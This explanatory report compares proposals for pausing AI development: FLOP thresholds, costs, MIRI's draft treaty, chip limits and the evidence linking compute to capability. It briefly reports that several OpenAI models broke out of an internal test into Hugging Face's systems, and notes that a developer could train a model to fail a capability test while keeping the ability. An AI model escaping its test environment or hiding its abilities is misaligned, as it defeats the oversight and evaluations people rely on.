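# Thresholds for pausing AI development: compute, capability and which developers are covered

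## What must a pause define before anyone can obey it?

A pause on AI development, or moratorium, is a rule that forbids a defined kind of AI work for a time or until conditions are met. Campaigners, researchers and, since December 2026, California legislators have proposed one, mostly because they worry that AI systems could soon do serious harm or escape human control. Any such rule needs a line between the work that must stop and the work that can continue. Where that line falls determines whether the rule binds only a handful of very rich companies or also covers startups and university laboratories.

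The best-known call for a pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The institute asked all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. GPT-4, OpenAI's newest language model, was then about a week old. The institute wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols.

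A research director who wanted to comply would not have known what "powerful" meant. It could refer to exam scores, the size of the model, the computing used to train it or the damage it could do. GPT-4 was also hard to use as a yardstick because OpenAI had kept its size and training details secret. If test scores were the measure, a lab might learn that it had broken the pause only after finishing the run. The institute named nobody to make the judgement. It also didn't say what to do about runs already under way. A lab two months into a three-month run could stop at once, finish, or continue until its model matched GPT-4, and each would be a fair reading of the text.

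Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute responded to the complaint in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It suggested the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for a model's power, so that a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. It also restated the request as a pause on models "larger than GPT-4", which it said only a very small pool of actors could train. Using computation as the measure was an improvement because a lab knows roughly how much it is about to use, but the institute didn't give a number for the threshold.

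Six months after the letter was published, The Guardian (2023) reported that it had more than 30,000 signatories but had failed to secure a pause. Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, told the paper that executives were locked in a "race to the bottom" and that he had never expected the letter to stop them. So the vague wording was probably not why the request failed, but it would have mattered a great deal if a government had tried to turn the request into law.

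The first publicly announced pauses at leading AI labs came in August 2026 and were self-imposed. Several of OpenAI's models had broken out of an internal test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had halted reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations went ahead. It had also suspended the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and then cleared the workloads to resume one by one.

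An engineer could follow that list, but outsiders had no way to check it, and OpenAI alone decided when each item ended. Soon afterwards, Anthropic announced a pause of several weeks on training unreleased models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed both slowdowns but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

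### Four choices

OpenAI could be specific because it was writing for its own staff. A rule for many companies must define four things in terms they will all interpret the same way: the activity it restricts, the measure that determines when the restriction takes effect, the unit that measure applies to, and the consequence of crossing the threshold.

Most proposals start with training, but a pause could instead cover research experiments, the use of a finished model inside the company, or the construction of data centres. The choice matters because the training run that produces a named model is a small part of the work behind it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6% of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3% and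 22.6%. The rest went on work such as trial runs, synthetic data and unreleased models. A ban on large final runs would leave most of that spending legal, and a company could put it into developing better methods to use once the ban ended. Data centres have the advantage of being visible to outsiders (the research institute Epoch AI tracks them with satellite images and building permits), but the same building may serve customers who have nothing to do with frontier research.

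The threshold for a pause can be set by computing, capability, chip holdings or spending. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, argues for computing because a developer can estimate it before training and an inspector can verify it afterwards. Capability is closer to what people fear, but nobody can test a model before it exists. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper that proposes pauses triggered by tests for dangerous abilities, notes that the 2023 calls for a moratorium were not linked to such tests. It also cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought labs should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Chip holdings and spending are cruder measures because they show what a company could do rather than what it is doing.

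A pause must also define the unit its limit applies to. If the limit applies to each training run, a company could train ten models just below it. If it applies to each developer, all ten count together, but a small side project that would have been harmless on its own may count too. If it applies to each data centre, a company could spread its work over several. Some proposals mix units and measures. SB 27, a California bill from December 2026, covers developers based on their research spending and the computing used for at least one of their models, then restricts what they may do with the rest of their computers.

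Crossing the threshold may trigger a ban, a need for approval, a delay or a duty to report, so two rules with the same threshold can have very different effects. The European Union's AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, attached duties such as reporting and evaluation to a compute threshold, whereas the draft treaties attach a prohibition. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using a threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny, because compute tracks risk only loosely. A ban needs a more accurate measure than a reporting duty does, because wrongly catching a harmless model would stop the developer from building it rather than just add some paperwork.

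### Pausing, pacing and ordinary regulation

Pacing means slowing frontier development without stopping it, for example by capping the computing power used for research or imposing a waiting period. The difference between pacing and a pause matters to the people who would have to follow the rules. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, noted that they were not asking any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the ability to slow down later, with a third party enforcing the slowdown for everyone, rather than a pause.

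Ordinary safety regulation lets a developer build AI as fast as it likes, provided it runs the tests, files the reports and keeps the safeguards that the law requires.

California legislators introduced bills of all three kinds on 7 December 2026. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) described part of the package as a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. In *RTFB*, a clause-by-clause reading of two of the bills, Mowshowitz (2026) treated AB 1 as a stronger version of the state's existing safety law and SB 27 as a bill to pace frontier development, and distinguished both from SB 11, an outright moratorium. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), that bill would cap the share of computing that the largest developers may spend on frontier research and make them wait before using a new model to automate that research.

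These categories overlap. Mowshowitz noted that SB 27 could also lead to absolute limits on capability, and a developer that had reached such a limit would effectively be paused. An approval rule can also act as a pause. The Future of Life Institute wanted protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". If a law required that proof before training and nobody could supply it, training would be paused indefinitely.

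### What happens in training, and how to count it

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts. In pre-training, the model works through an enormous body of general text, predicting each next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch of errors. Post-training covers every later change to the model, including fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program reinforces whatever scored well. Inference is running the trained model to get answers. One answer takes very little computing, but a popular model gives so many that inference can in time use several orders of magnitude more computing than training. Reinforcement learning blurs the boundary between training and inference because the model has to produce a great many answers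 to learn from.

The unit for this arithmetic is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP measures the total number of operations, while FLOP per second measures speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. A slow cluster can therefore reach any total if it runs for long enough.

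For pre-training, a simple formula gives the total to a good approximation:

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from how training works. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction, which makes 2 FLOP. Working backwards from the error to find out how each parameter should change costs about twice as much, another 4. Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text:

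6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

These are roughly the dimensions of Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024. Many models now use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters go into the formula.

The formula leaves out post-training, failed runs and experiments. There is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, so it is unsettled whether a rule should leave them out too. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run. The EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, so one model can have two correct totals.

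### From a university cluster to the frontier

FLOP convert into money through the time they take on a chip:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Denain and Wu assume a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, which is that of Nvidia's H100 and its Chinese-market version, the H800. They also assume that pre-training achieves 15% to 35% of that peak (its utilisation) and that a chip rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. With the middle values, 10^24 FLOP takes 1.1 million chip-hours and costs about $2.5 million. Across the full ranges, the cost runs from $1.2 million to $5.6 million. With the middle values, training the 70-billion-parameter model would cost about $16 million and take 1,000 chips nearly ten months.

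The table applies the middle value at each step. The compute figures for particular models come from Epoch AI, which had to estimate many of them.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Rough cost in rented chips | Models near this size | Typical developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | $25,000 | 1.7 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | University groups, very small firms |
| 10^23 | $250,000 | Stable Diffusion 3 (somewhat below) | Young startups, large academic projects |
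| 10^24 | $2.5 million | Llama 3 8B, DeepSeek-V2 | Startups with venture capital, research teams at larger firms |
| 10^25 | $25 million | Inflection-2, Mistral Large; GPT-4 at about twice this | Heavily funded AI companies |
| 10^26 | $250 million | Claude Opus 4 (a speculative estimate) | The leading developers |
| 5 × 10^26 | $1.3 billion | Grok 3, Grok 4 | The leading developers |

The bottom rows probably overstate what the owner of a data centre pays. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts Epoch's estimates up to July 2026, which spread the purchase price of the hardware over its working life. On that basis, the most expensive run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4. The leading developers can afford such sums. *Epoch AI's Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter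 of 2026 alone, or forty times the table's price for a run of 10^26 FLOP. A startup with $5 million for chips, by contrast, could buy about 2 × 10^24 FLOP in all. If it divided its budget as the companies in Denain and Wu's study did, its final model would get only a few times 10^23 FLOP.

xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, had the largest training run with a public estimate. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which would put the largest runs of late 2026 above 10^27 FLOP. At that rate, a threshold set at today's frontier would be a tenth of the frontier in about seventeen months. Low thresholds are difficult because nobody has a full list of the models they would cover. Epoch AI warns that for thresholds well below the frontier, such as 10^23 FLOP, the true number of published models could easily be four times its projections.

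With these figures we can test the institute's substitute wording, "larger than GPT-4". Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, GPT-4 Turbo at 2.2 × 10^25 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at 1.6 × 10^25. By these estimates, the pause would have covered GPT-4 Turbo but not Claude 3 Opus. But Epoch inferred the figure for Claude 3 Opus from its test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so an outside inspector could not have told whether the model was larger than GPT-4.

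Anthropic's engineers would have known their total training compute, and OpenAI could have published GPT-4's, but a pause would still have had to define which compute counts. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but probably more when experiments are included. A pause on models trained with more compute than GPT-4.5 would therefore have allowed GPT-5 if only final runs counted, and probably forbidden it if experiments counted too.

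## At what scale would the draft treaties stop training?

The Future of Life Institute never set a numerical threshold for its pause. Researchers and campaigners have since written several draft treaties and plans that would ban training above limits of between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. At the middle of Denain and Wu's price range, a 10^24 run costs $2.5 million and a 10^27 run costs $2.5 billion. The lowest limit could cover a startup with a good funding round. The essayist Anthony Aguirre proposed the 10^27 limit in 2025, when it would have stopped nobody.

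### The MIRI draft

The most detailed text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every kind of thinking. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote fifteen model treaty articles and a commentary. The United States and China would lead the agreement and bring in other countries. Scher and colleagues expect the halt might have to last for decades.

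Member countries would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval in advance. The developer would have to show the treaty's technical body all the training code and data, estimate the total FLOP, and wait for written consent from both the American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre. It could use only methods from an approved list, and the technical body could halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities. Below 10^22 FLOP, developers would not need approval.

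A run of 10^22 FLOP costs only about $25,000, so two superpowers would be sending inspectors to some very small projects. Anyone who broke the limits without permission could face a severe penalty, because the treaty's members would presume they were trying to build superintelligence.

The draft sets a separate, lower limit for post-training, which it bans above 10^23 FLOP. It counts any further training of a model that existed before the treaty as post-training, and the limit is lower because of these older models. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Many of these are free to download, and no treaty could recall them. The draft would let people keep using them but not retrain them on a large scale.

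The draft would also require anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place to keep them in a facility that the treaty's inspectors monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. To stop people from splitting a large cluster into small ones, the rule also adds together chips in different places if fast connections link them or if they work on the same job. Owners would keep their chips, but some would have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely.

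### How the chip limit supports the ban

A ban on large training runs is easy to break in secret if anyone can own enough chips for one. Scher and colleagues therefore chose a cluster too slow to reach the banned amount of training compute in a practical time. They assume that each H100 runs at half its peak 8-bit speed, or about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second, which is also its peak 16-bit speed.

10^24 ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 730 days

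The authors call these assumptions "realistic but optimistic". The same run would take eight years at a quarter of the 16-bit peak, which is the middle of the range that Denain and Wu use. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* adds that even a two-year run would be unprecedented, and that the authorities might discover it before it finished.

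The chip limit gives much less protection against heavy post-training. By the same arithmetic, 16 chips reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days, so the owner of a legal cluster could download a powerful model and break the post-training ban in that time. The same chips reach 10^22 FLOP, above which developers must seek approval, in about a week. Scher and colleagues accept that people could use undeclared chips to get that far.

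All of this depends on finding the people who have more than 16 chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a cluster can get before outsiders can no longer detect it. Satellites work well down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, because a data centre of that size draws around 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. At 1,000, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or a supermarket, and at 100 the whole facility fits into a 12-metre container.

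The next table lists those sizes alongside the time each cluster would need at the speed Scher and colleagues assume. The times don't account for the efficiency that large clusters lose in passing data between chips.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP | Can outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 2,000 years | No |
| 100 | 4 months | 320 years | No |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | Hard to tell from an ordinary building |
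| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 years | Usually, unless the owner hides it |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months | Yes, and hiding it is difficult |

Someone with one container of chips could break a training ban set at 10^24 FLOP within four months. To break a ban set at 10^27 FLOP within a few years, they would need a cluster large enough for satellites to spot. However, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner worked hard to hide them. They estimate that on the order of a million AI chips may have no traceable owner.

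Scher and colleagues suggest other ways to find clusters besides satellites. Governments could require owners to report their clusters, search sales records and interview the technicians who build data centres. They could also track every new chip from the factory, so that the search for hidden chips would only have to succeed once. But Scher and colleagues concede that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. MIRI admits that a limit of 16 chips probably can't be monitored reliably, though it says it might have to lower the limit to eight.

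### Why MIRI put the ban below the frontier

Developers passed the proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP some time ago. The Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 and OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so training either again would be illegal. Scher and colleagues describe their limit as slightly below the compute used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. That is a fair comparison with DeepSeek, but it understates the cut, because Grok 4, released a month earlier, used around 500 times the limit.

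MIRI would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but settled for compute because a developer can't test a model before training it. Its main reason for choosing a low threshold is that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence. MIRI rejects using scaling laws to estimate this. These are formulas, fitted to past training runs, that predict how a model's errors in guessing text will shrink as compute grows. But you can't infer from a small error in guessing text whether the model can, say, run a research programme. The formulas also assume that methods and data stay the same, and both are improving quickly. So MIRI calls its threshold a gamble. It is betting that 10^24 FLOP will not be enough for a superintelligence with the methods that exist when the treaty begins, and that secret research will not make 10^22 FLOP enough, since nobody would be checking runs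 below that level.

It argues that this much uncertainty calls for a wide margin, just as a driver who knows there is a cliff somewhere ahead in the fog should brake hard. That argument supports a low limit, but not 10^24 in particular, since the same reasoning would support 10^23. MIRI chose not to go lower partly because it wants people to have the most advanced AI that is still safe.

MIRI also thought the best models of late 2025 might be close to dangerous. AI companies had begun to say they couldn't rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, and there were anecdotal reports of AI speeding up research inside the companies. This concern has grown since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

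But that episode also counts against the draft. Scher and colleagues would let people continue to use existing models, assuming that none is dangerous enough to threaten humanity. They acknowledge that if a model capable of catastrophe had already been trained, governments would have to control inference as well, with much more intrusive inspections. The assumption that existing models are safe enough becomes riskier the longer negotiators wait.

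A delay before the treaty takes effect would also weaken the compute limit. MIRI imagined a treaty taking effect one to two years after publication, and it cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold a year. On that estimate, after two years a training run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what had taken 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the start, which is more than DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B used. A limit that seemed in 2025 to restrict developers to weaker models than those would therefore, after a two-year delay, allow new ones at least as good.

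Scher and colleagues point to arms treaties as precedents. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 forced the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 made the United States and the Soviet Union each retire more than four thousand nuclear warheads. Both treaties show that countries have sometimes agreed to limits below what they already had. They are less helpful for working out the details of an AI treaty, because countries can count and destroy warships and warheads but can't withdraw a downloadable model.

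### The other proposals

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, had already proposed a ban above 10^24 FLOP, which he called the Moratorium Threshold. His terms were harsher than MIRI's because countries would have to prohibit possessing and using systems above the limit as well as developing them. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about twenty times that much compute, so the treaty, read literally, would have banned a product that the public was already using.

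Miotti's lower limit, the Danger Threshold, stood at 10^21 FLOP. Above it, developers and users would have to show that they followed safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits. At Denain and Wu's middle prices, 10^21 FLOP costs about $2,500, so the audit could easily cost more than the model. (Miotti counted operations in a 32-bit format and Scher and colleagues use a 16-bit one as their baseline, so the two limits of 10^24 aren't exactly equal.)

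*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), a companion policy report, recommended compute limits and a multinational laboratory for advanced AI safety work. Miotti and other colleagues later developed a fuller plan, *A Narrow Path*, which the campaign group ControlAI calls its comprehensive policy proposal in its *2025 AI Action Plan Comments*. By then the threshold for the ban had risen a thousandfold. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the plan would prohibit training above 10^27 FLOP and processing speeds above 10^19 FLOP per second, equivalent to about 10,000 H100s. Developers would need a licence from 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 FLOP per second, about 100 H100s.

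Aguirre also chose 10^27 FLOP. He set out his caps in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. His 10^27 covers all the computing behind a model's output, including its training, and it includes more than the other proposals do. If a company trains a small model on the output of a large one, the *Appendixes* to the essay count the large model's training too, so the company couldn't get around the cap by using a model that exceeds it to train a smaller one.

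Aguirre's second cap, 10^20 FLOP per second, limits how fast a trained model can run, which none of the training limits do. Companies would also have to report the total compute used for models above 10^25 FLOP in training or 10^18 FLOP per second when running. Koopmanschap and Barten describe this reporting requirement as licensing, but in Aguirre's text licences depend on capability.

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants a treaty to forbid training general AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4" unless their safety can be guaranteed. Unlike the Future of Life Institute, it defines that threshold. A system would be covered if it used more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute, had more than 10^12 parameters, or was expected to exceed GPT-4's abilities. An international agency would also have to approve new training runs for models above a smaller size, which PauseAI suggests setting at a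 billion parameters. Training a billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^21 FLOP, which MIRI would allow without approval.

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about twice the compute limit, so a rule meant for models more powerful than GPT-4 would also have covered GPT-4.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a companion treaty similar to the MIRI draft. Its *Article IV* would let developers train below 10^22 FLOP without oversight and require countries to halt any run they found above the treaty's limits. Two thirds of the treaty's executive council could approve an exception, whereas either the United States or China could block one under the MIRI draft.

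| Proposal | Measure | Limit | What happens above it | Lower tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Training compute | 10^24 FLOP | Ban | Approval and monitoring from 10^22 |
| MIRI draft | Post-training compute | 10^23 FLOP | Ban | Approval and monitoring from 10^22 |
| MIRI draft | Chips held or linked together | 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only in monitored facilities | None |
| Miotti's treaty | Training compute (32-bit) | 10^24 FLOP | Ban on development, possession and use | Proof of safeguards from 10^21 |
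| PauseAI | Compute, size or expected ability | 10^25 FLOP, 10^12 parameters or better than GPT-4 | Ban unless safety is guaranteed | Approval from, for example, 1 billion parameters |
| *A Narrow Path* | Training compute | 10^27 FLOP | Ban | Licence from 10^25 |
| *A Narrow Path* | Processing speed | 10^19 FLOP per second | Ban | Licence from 10^17 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | All compute behind an output | 10^27 FLOP | Ban | Reporting from 10^25 |
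| *Keep the Future Human* | Speed of running a model | 10^20 FLOP per second | Ban | Reporting from 10^18 |

### Why the numbers are so far apart

The proposals would treat a new model the size of DeepSeek-R1 very differently. Scher and colleagues would ban it, and so would Miotti. *A Narrow Path* wouldn't require its developer to get a licence for the training compute, and Aguirre wouldn't require a report. PauseAI's compute test would also allow it, but the developer would have to judge beforehand whether the model would be better than GPT-4.

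Part of the gap comes from disagreement about how much compute is dangerous, but Aguirre doesn't claim that everything below 10^27 FLOP is safe. He accepts that a compute cap is unlikely to prevent a disruptive AGI unless the cap is quite low. He would deal with AGI mainly by making developers liable for harm and requiring them to prove that their systems are safe, with the cap as a backstop against runaway progress to superintelligence. MIRI relies much more on its limit. It doesn't think regulators, or anyone else, would know how to make such systems safe, so the limit has to stop them from being built.

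Aguirre also chose 10^27 because no system had yet used that much compute. The largest training runs have probably passed it since, so a cap that would not have stopped any developer in early 2025 would now stop the leading companies, but hardly anyone else.

The length of the halt matters just as much. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, it falls a thousandfold in a little over six years, which is the ratio between Aguirre's cap and MIRI's. Over twenty years it would fall by a factor of about three billion, and no fixed limit could remain effective. Scher and colleagues, who plan for a halt lasting decades, therefore combine their limits with restrictions on research into better methods. Miotti's treaty and Aguirre's plan allow the limits to be lowered later. *A Narrow Path* is meant to work for at least 20 years with a ban at 10^27, so it would have to rely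 mainly on its other rules.

The drafters also have different aims. MIRI points out that someone worried about job losses might want a limit so low that nobody ever trains a model better than today's, because even a small improvement could put more people out of work. MIRI only wants to prevent superintelligence and other unacceptably dangerous systems, and hopes these are well beyond today's best models. Since it can't tell how far beyond, it recommends staying below the frontier anyway. Both aims lead to much the same limit for now. If researchers learned where the danger begins, MIRI could raise its limit, but someone trying to protect jobs would have no reason to.

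PauseAI's wording comes closest to a ban on any advance, but its baseline is a model from March 2023, which developers have long since surpassed. Adopting this wording today would limit everyone to training models no more advanced than those of several years ago, even though the campaign presents it as a pause.

Political considerations favour higher thresholds. Aguirre stresses that his plan would impose requirements on only a few large companies and that most buyers of computer hardware would notice nothing. He also endorses *A Narrow Path*, but thinks it would take more political will than his own proposal. MIRI concedes that the will for its agreement doesn't exist yet, and proposes to build up to it in stages. It also recognises that larger runs are easier to monitor, but chose not to weigh this heavily. That choice is consistent with its view of the danger, but it means that enforcing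 the strictest ban depends on detecting the clusters that are hardest to find.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a compute threshold above which developers would have to undergo audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would run the system and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. The Existential Risk Observatory, where two of the three authors work, calls this a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Because crossing the threshold would trigger audits and not a ban, drafters could set it low enough to cover more developers. But the institutes would then need another way to decide when a model had become too dangerous to continue developing.

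## How well does training compute track dangerous capability?

All the draft treaties limit training compute as a proxy for what the finished model will be able to do, which nobody can measure before training. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that compute is the best measure available for picking out models that may be dangerous, but that it is too crude to decide what should happen to those models. A ban would use compute to make that decision.

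### The case for counting compute

Developers already have to estimate a training run's compute in advance, because a leading run ties up tens of thousands of chips and costs millions of dollars. A rule can therefore apply before the model exists, for example by requiring protection against theft from the first day of training. Outsiders can also check the figure. A cloud company knows how long a customer used its chips, so it could confirm the total without seeing the customer's code or data.

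Compute limits are also harder to get around than capability tests. A company that cuts compute to stay under a limit gets a weaker model if its methods stay the same. But it could train a model to fail a test while keeping the ability being tested.

Training runs that use more compute also cost more, so a high threshold spares startups and universities, at least at first. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so more firms will be able to afford a run of any given size. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, 165 models will have passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and 81 will have passed 10^26.

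The link between compute and danger is the weakest part of the case for compute thresholds. Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They describe three steps from one to the other. More compute lowers a model's error in predicting text, lower error tends to go with greater ability, and greater ability tends to bring greater risk. Each step has exceptions, and the last also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

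They would therefore use training compute only as a first filter. Crossing the threshold would oblige a developer to notify the authorities and test the model, and the test results would determine which safeguards it needed. Their general rule is that the cruder the measure, the less burdensome and less final its consequences should be. The EU's AI Act roughly follows this rule and allows mistakes to be corrected in both directions. A developer whose model passes 10^25 FLOP can try to show that the model poses no systemic risk and so escape the extra duties. The European Commission can also apply those duties to a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its number of users.

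A ban on training has neither remedy. If it blocks a harmless model, nobody discovers the mistake because the model is never trained. If a dangerous model falls below the compute limit, its developer has broken no rule and may have had no duty to test it. MIRI is willing to block many harmless models to avoid missing a dangerous one, but that only works if models below its limit are weak.

### What scaling laws can predict

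The first link in the chain, from compute to error, is the best established. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from this scaling law:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain however large the model became, because text is never fully predictable. Researchers estimate A, B and the two exponents from data. A larger model shrinks the second term and more text shrinks the third, but each doubling reduces the loss by less than the one before. A company can train a few small models, fit the curve and predict the loss of a much larger one.

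The curve does not show which tasks the larger model will be able to do, as MIRI objects. Suppose a task has ten steps and fails if any step is wrong. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task in about 11% of its attempts. That rises to about 60% if it gets each step right 95% of the time, and about 90% at 99%. Steady improvement on individual steps can therefore look like a sudden new ability to do the whole task.

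*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, gives GPT-3 as an example of such a jump. Early versions scored close to zero on arithmetic until performance rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers reply that these jumps come from all-or-nothing marking, and that a test with partial credit would show gradual progress. The article accepts that this may be so but says all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter, as with self-driving cars, where people care how often they crash. All-or-nothing results also matter for cyberattacks, which either get into a system or don't.

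If the sceptics are right, a regulator could in principle find the underlying smooth measure and forecast from it, though Heim and Koessler warn that finding it is itself hard. The evidence is also thin, as researchers often fit scaling laws to fewer than 100 models, according to Hooker (2024) in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She reports that coding ability has improved fairly predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have been much more erratic. A threshold may therefore be easier to justify for some dangers than for others.

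### How much of a model's ability does compute explain?

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared the scores of 809 language models on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark, with each model's training compute, release date and developer. The models were released between October 2022 and March 2025. Ten times more compute multiplied a model's odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to about 69%.

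Compute nevertheless explained only 32% of the variation in scores across all the models. Even among models from the same developer and period, those at the 10th percentile for efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match those at the 90th. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, the gap was 186-fold. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers had aimed their training at mathematics. If so, a developer who aimed at a dangerous skill might also get far more of it than an inspector would expect from the compute total.

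At the frontier, by contrast, compute accounted for 80% to 90% of the best models' performance. The top-scoring model at the end of the period had used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the top scorer at the start, and no improvement in methods came close to matching that increase. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, defends thresholds on the same ground, that the frontier language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute.

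Training compute is therefore a good way to tell which developers are at the frontier, but it ranks the rest poorly. It works for a rule meant to monitor the leading companies. It works much less well for MIRI's ban, because the ban's threshold of 10^24 FLOP is far below the frontier, and at that level a model's ability depends heavily on who trained it and how.

### How fast a limit ages

Any fixed compute limit also weakens with algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods and data that lets developers reach the same performance with less compute. MIRI cites a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed, a figure from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. They added time to the scaling law, so that a parameter or a token could count for more in a newer model than in an older one. They then estimated the yearly rates that best fitted 231 models from 2012 to 2023, measuring performance by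 how well each model predicted standard collections of text. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The study covers pre-training only.

Several other estimates are close to this. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5× a year by comparing models within two families. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists Ho's figure alongside a guess of about 4× from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of about 3× based on the falling price of using open models.

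Studies that measure what newer models can do, and so capture some of the gains from post-training, mostly find faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places the ability of 179 models and the difficulty of 38 benchmarks on one scale, so that models can be compared even if they never took the same test. Its main method implies that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls about 6× a year.

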